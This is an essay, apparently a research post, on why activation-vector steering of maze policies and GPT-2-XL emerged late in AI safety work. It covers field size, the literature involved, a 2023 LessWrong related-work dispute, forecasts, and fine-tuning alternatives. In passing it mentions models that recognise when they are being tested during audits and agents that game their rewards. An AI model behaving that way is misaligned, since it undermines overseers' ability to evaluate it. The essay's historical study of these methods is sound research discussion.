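| Trained policies that play from the screen image | 2015 | DeepMind's agents for Atari games |
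| The maze policy's network design | 2018 | DeepMind's IMPALA agent |
| The language model that the group steered | November 2019 | OpenAI's full release of GPT-2-XL |
| The Maze game | December 2019 | OpenAI's release of Procgen |
| Trained maze policies with the wrong goal | 2021 | The networks of Langosco and colleagues |

The maze experiment therefore could not have been run in its exact form before December 2019. After that, anyone could have trained a suitable policy. The policy probably didn't need to have learned the wrong goal, because the cheese vector also worked on networks trained with the cheese placed across a much larger region. The group first tried the vector in January 2023, about three years after the experiment became possible.

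The gap is less than two years if counted from when ready-made networks became available, and about seven if any policy that plays from images is enough. Turner evidently considered Atari agents a fair test, since he made a forecast about them. For the language experiment, the gap is three and a half years.

Hardware limits didn't cause any of the delay, since the maze policy is small and computing a cheese vector only requires running it twice. Training the policy takes most of the compute, but DeepMind had already trained agents on dozens of Atari games by 2015.

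### How many people could have tried it

Few people worked on AI safety in those years. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, collected estimates of the number of full-time technical researchers: about 30 in 2017, 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. He put the number for 2022 at about 300, though other estimates from that year were between 100 and 200. *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety in 2018* reports that about 8,500 people attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2018.

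The late use of vector steering in safety research is unsurprising even if nothing in particular delayed it, because the field was growing quickly. If the number of safety researchers rose steadily from 30 to 50 between 2017 and 2020, they did about 160 person-years of work in those four years. In 2021 and 2022, they did roughly 200 to 400. McAleese also fitted a growth rate of 28% a year, at which half of all the work ever done falls within the most recent 2.8 years. If every person-year is equally likely to produce a given idea, and somebody has found it by January 2023, there is a 50% chance that they found it after early 2020.

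The early counts are uncertain. McAleese's update, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, put the number of researchers in 2015 at about 50. A reader who remembered that year guessed at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. His model had assumed that each organization had its current number of staff from its founding year onwards.

Many of these researchers weren't working on trained networks. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the largest technical group at the end of 2016 was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit with seven research fellows. Its agenda put little emphasis on deep learning. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one.

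AI Impacts recommended finding more people to lead work on a newer agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which did concern machine learning. Its five problems were harmful side effects, agents that game their rewards, supervision with limited feedback, safe exploration and unfamiliar inputs. Researchers working on these problems could have used an edited policy but had no particular reason to make one.

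Thousands of machine-learning researchers outside safety didn't publish the experiment either, so a shortage of safety researchers can't fully explain the delay. Merel and colleagues and the Policy Dissection group came close while pursuing their own goals. Most people who wanted an agent to behave differently could instead change its reward and retrain it.

### What the maze group had read

The idea for the cheese vector came from research on language models, not image generators. In their March 2023 post, Mini and colleagues said that Turner took it from work on a "truth vector", and that the group preferred a quick experiment to a literature review.

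The truth vector comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns and colleagues, 2022). The method turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and records the model's activations for both. It then trains a linear probe that gives the statements probabilities p and q of being true, by minimizing

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second term penalizes giving both statements a probability of 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the loss, while 0.9 and 0.1 add only 0.01. The probe therefore finds a direction that separates true statements from false ones without needing labels.

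This method reads a property and doesn't change the model's behaviour. But like the cheese vector, which uses two pictures of a maze, it compares activations for two inputs that differ in one respect. The paper that suggested such comparisons appeared in December 2022, and safety researchers were reading it. The group ran its experiment the following month, so the step from comparing activations to changing behaviour took weeks.

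This supports the view that safety researchers took up the idea late because they read different papers from people working on image generators. It also shows that people could have the idea without reading the image papers. A safety researcher in 2020 could have started from word-vector arithmetic, which was already famous.

Ignorance of earlier work may have had more effect on how promising the idea looked. On 9 March 2023, Turner raised his estimate of the chance that the method would work in language models, and said that learning about related work was one reason. The March post cited the sentiment arithmetic of Subramani and colleagues but not the work on image generators. The group discussed that work in its May post on GPT-2-XL.

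### The 2023 dispute over related work

The May post started an argument on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers. Much of it is in *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*. Dan H asked for a more thorough related work section, saying that empirical papers usually mention ten or more related works. He had looked for a discussion of task arithmetic, Ilharco and colleagues' method of adding and subtracting weights, and had found one sentence in a footnote.

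Oliver Habryka, a moderator, replied that he had counted about ten related works. Daniel Filan suggested that Dan H had mistaken a gap in the formatting for the end of the section. Dan H agreed, but still wanted a proper comparison with task arithmetic. Another reader, Thomas Kwa, had called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen. Dan H asked what it implied about the safety community's ability to spot progress if a similar idea from outside the community had attracted little notice within it.

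One person replied that task arithmetic requires fine-tuning on a lot of data, while the new method only requires running the model on a pair of short prompts. Dan H asked whether the more efficient method performed worse. David Dalrymple agreed that comparing the two methods directly would be sensible, for example at reducing toxicity.

Jacob Steinhardt, who posts as jsteinhardt, took Dan H's side. He wrote that he couldn't tell whether the post was basically the same as the task arithmetic paper, and that other experts had given up on raising such points. Turner answered that the two methods were very different, that his group had cited 14 papers, and that he had written the section with Steinhardt's earlier criticism of the forum in mind. Steinhardt had said that he read almost none of the forum's posts on AI because few explained how they related to earlier work.

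Steinhardt then objected at length that the group had adapted "some well-explored ideas" to a use that interested it. He thought the closest comparison was researchers' earlier work editing the activations of vision models. In his view, it made little difference whether one edits weights or activations, or works with images or text. He also didn't think it mattered much whether one learns a direction or takes an average, since averaging is roughly one step of gradient descent.

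The last point is easy to check for a linear probe. Start with all its weights at zero, so that it gives every example a probability of ½. With n examples that have the property and n that don't, the first step moves the weights in the direction

½ (sum of h with the property) − ½ (sum of h without it) = (n/2) v,

where v is the difference vector. But further steps can turn the probe away from v, and this matters for steering. In *AxBench*, difference vectors steered more than twice as well as fully trained probes. Methods that look like variations on one idea can thus perform quite differently, which is a reason for the experimental comparisons that Dan H wanted.

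Turner thanked Steinhardt and said the comment would probably improve the post and the upcoming paper. Kwa took a brief look at the task arithmetic paper and said he was very impressed by it as well.

The thread is good evidence that some enthusiastic readers didn't know the earlier work, but weaker evidence about what caused the delay. The paper at the centre of the dispute was only five months old, so neglecting it couldn't have held anyone back in 2020. The image work that Steinhardt mentioned is more relevant to the delay.

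The two critics were also part of the AI safety field. McAleese counted Steinhardt's research group among the safety organizations of 2022, and Dan H wrote about existential risk from AI and helped write *Representation Engineering*, a paper on steering that appeared in October 2023. So some safety researchers knew the wider literature, but they hadn't published a steered policy or language model by early 2023 either.

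Missing citations are also common within a single field. In April 2024, Dan H and his coauthor Andy Zou complained that a new post on a "refusal direction" in language models repeated part of their paper. Andy Arditi, who co-wrote the post, denied that it was duplicate work but accepted that his group should have cited the paper.

### Forecasts made before the results

Researchers may have skipped the experiment because they expected it to fail. The best evidence on this comes from forecasts that Turner wrote down early in the maze project. The table gives his probabilities.

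| Forecast | At first | 4 March 2023 | 9 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference vectors work on Atari agents | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| They do at least as well as the CoinRun buzzsaw edit | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| They can quickly change what drives a language model's behaviour | 60% | 35% | 65% |

The first and third forecasts fell because the group had tried other vectors in the maze and failed. The second fell because Turner realized that buzzsaws, unlike the cheese, move around the screen. All three rose again after further results.

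In *All of TurnTrout's Comments + Replies*, Turner later claimed credit for having been "extremely prescient". Immediately after seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes, he had given the technique a 60% chance of working on language models. That was not a confident prediction, and two months later he thought failure was more likely than success. One of his teammates was also sceptical, arguing that if the general idea were true, more than one vector should work in the maze. Turner agreed, and decided he would become much more pessimistic if he couldn't find a second one within a day. He gave his first idea for the top-right vector a 30% chance of working.

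The result surprised him partly because he had expected unusual activations to disrupt the network's computations. A reader of the second maze post wrote that he had lost interest in editing models for a similar reason. He had looked into it as a way to give models new goals, but the edits were finicky and broke the models' internal computations. The maze results made him consider returning to the idea.

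Others expected edits to work but thought they would have to change more activations than proved necessary. Before publishing its results, the group invited readers to answer questions about the maze policy. One reader gave only a 15% chance that hand-editing activations could not steer the mouse to a range of places, but also only a 10% chance that changing 0.01% of them would be enough. The group managed it, though not for every place, by changing a single activation, or 0.003% of the total.

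Low expectations alone are a poor reason to skip such a quick test. The top-right vector took five minutes of thought, and a 30% chance of an important success is worth a day's work. Doubt better explains why nobody persisted after a failure. If the cheese vector had not worked, the group's unsuccessful attempts at other vectors in January 2023 might have ended the project.

### What earlier models could do

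Perhaps safety researchers had little reason to steer models before 2023. Image generators have no awareness of being tested, and a model that can only continue product reviews has no hidden plans. Small models also represented the meaning of prompts less accurately, so a pair of prompts was a less reliable way to specify a property.

This explains part of the longer delay, but not its last three years. The group steered GPT-2-XL with the prompts "Love" and "Hate", and this model had been available since November 2019. Someone could also have used labelled sentences instead of prompts, as White had used labelled photographs. Policies with the wrong goal were possible before 2021, since the same fault can arise in CoinRun, which OpenAI had released in December 2018.

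Larger models may also be harder to steer. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an informal experiment that used vectors made from pairs of prompts about owls and hawks to change models' answers when asked what type of bird a caracara is. Smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still write code fairly well, but larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. The experiment used only one question and measured general ability with five coding problems, so it is weak evidence about other properties. Still, if steering had been delayed because it needed larger models, one would expect the opposite result.

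The lack of capable models explains the delay in specific safety uses much better than it explains the delay in the first experiments. In 2020, researchers could have shown that adding vectors steers a language model, but they had no model on which to try the later safety uses. The persona vectors method needs a model that can play a malicious character on request, and Anthropic's audits need one that can recognize when it is being tested.

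### Other ways to change behaviour

Safety researchers could already change a model's behaviour by training it on human feedback, so they had good reason to try that before vector steering. In 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips, and in 2019 OpenAI used the same approach to fine-tune GPT-2 to write more positive text. Training on human feedback later became the standard way to make language models helpful and harmless.

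The preference for training was still visible in 2023. The reader who answered the group's questions about the maze gave a 60% chance that further reinforcement learning would prove more promising than editing for making the mouse seek cheese more or less often. Langosco and colleagues had shown in CoinRun how well more varied training can work. Less than two weeks after the GPT-2-XL post, Kwa wrote that he now considered human feedback more impressive than editing activations for what it gets systems to do, though he still thought that editing opened up more promising directions.

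Redwood Research, a safety organization, had worked on a problem that suits steering well: stopping a language model from writing text in which someone gets hurt. It used fine-tuning and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model fail and trains on them. After the May post, a reader wondered whether subtracting a "violence vector" would have worked better. Dan H had complained that Redwood's approach was itself not new. He guessed that about a hundred earlier papers had used a similar search, though he was glad that Redwood had investigated it.

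Better models made steering more useful for some purposes, but they also made prompting a stronger alternative. Kurzeja and a coauthor trained steering vectors for Google's Gemini 1.5 models. The vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by more than 10%. After an update to the models, prompting improved so much that the vectors no longer beat it, and the project ended.

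Good alternatives help explain why safety researchers gave steering a low priority. They don't explain why nobody tried it as a way of understanding a network, since fine-tuning changes the network being studied. In 2020, Hilton and colleagues removed directions from a CoinRun agent with the aim of understanding it.

### Counterexamples to simple neglect

The CoinRun edits count against most of these explanations. The researchers were concerned about safety and had a trained policy, which they edited along meaningful directions, so they evidently expected edits to have an effect. They also knew the image work, since one of them, Goh, had written in 2017 about changing faces and captions by adding vectors. Yet they removed directions to test an interpretation, and did not publish an attempt to redirect the agent by adding one. Attention, reading and pessimism can't explain this. Removing a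 direction may simply have been the natural way to test what the agent uses it for.

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a gender direction from word vectors to prevent harm. Whether this counts as safety research depends on the definition. McAleese counted only work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excluded, for example, work on AI bias and the safety of self-driving cars. Bolukbasi and colleagues were working on bias, and the main test of Policy Dissection in 2022 concerned self-driving car safety. Under a broader definition, vector edits were first used for safety in 2016, and in 2023 one community adopted them for its own concerns.

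Another case is task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues published in December 2022, before the maze group's first post. They tested it on toxic text, which safety researchers also study. The two groups reached related methods within weeks of each other.

Other groups developed similar methods at about the same time. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues changed facts in the language model GPT-J by adding an optimized vector to its activations. Merullo and colleagues found that a vector a model used to map Poland to Warsaw could also map China to Beijing. Neel Nanda changed the moves of a network trained on the board game Othello by adding probe directions. Shared conditions are a more likely explanation for this timing than one group's luck.

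### The limits of one history

It is hard to say which conditions mattered most. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of safety researchers grew, language models improved and more people studied the models' activations. These changes happened together and only once, so we can't separate their effects by looking at the dates.

The dates also cover only published work, so they may miss earlier attempts that failed. If five groups had each tried one vector on one policy before 2023, each with the 30% chance of success that Turner gave his first top-right vector, the chance of all five failing would have been 0.7⁵, or about 17%. They would probably not have published, and it would now look as if nobody had tried. Difference vectors do nothing useful in the gridworld of Poupart and colleagues and steer the Heist agent poorly, so failure was a real possibility, and the maze group may have been lucky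 in its choice of network.

How much the delay mattered depends on how useful steering is, and the evidence is mixed. Braun (2026) reports that steering vectors work on average, but their effects vary between inputs and are unreliable for many kinds of behaviour. If steering mostly duplicates what prompting and fine-tuning can do, researchers would have gained little by starting three years earlier. If it is mainly useful for audits, an earlier start could have helped only indirectly, by giving researchers time to understand the method better before models could recognize tests.

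Some of that understanding already existed. Braun found that steering is more reliable when the activation differences in the training data point in similar directions, and since 2015 researchers had been measuring how parallel the offsets between word vectors are. In 2016, long before Anthropic's auditors ran into a similar problem, White corrected a vector that also changed a second property. Safety researchers could have learned to check for both problems from these older papers, without waiting for a more capable model.
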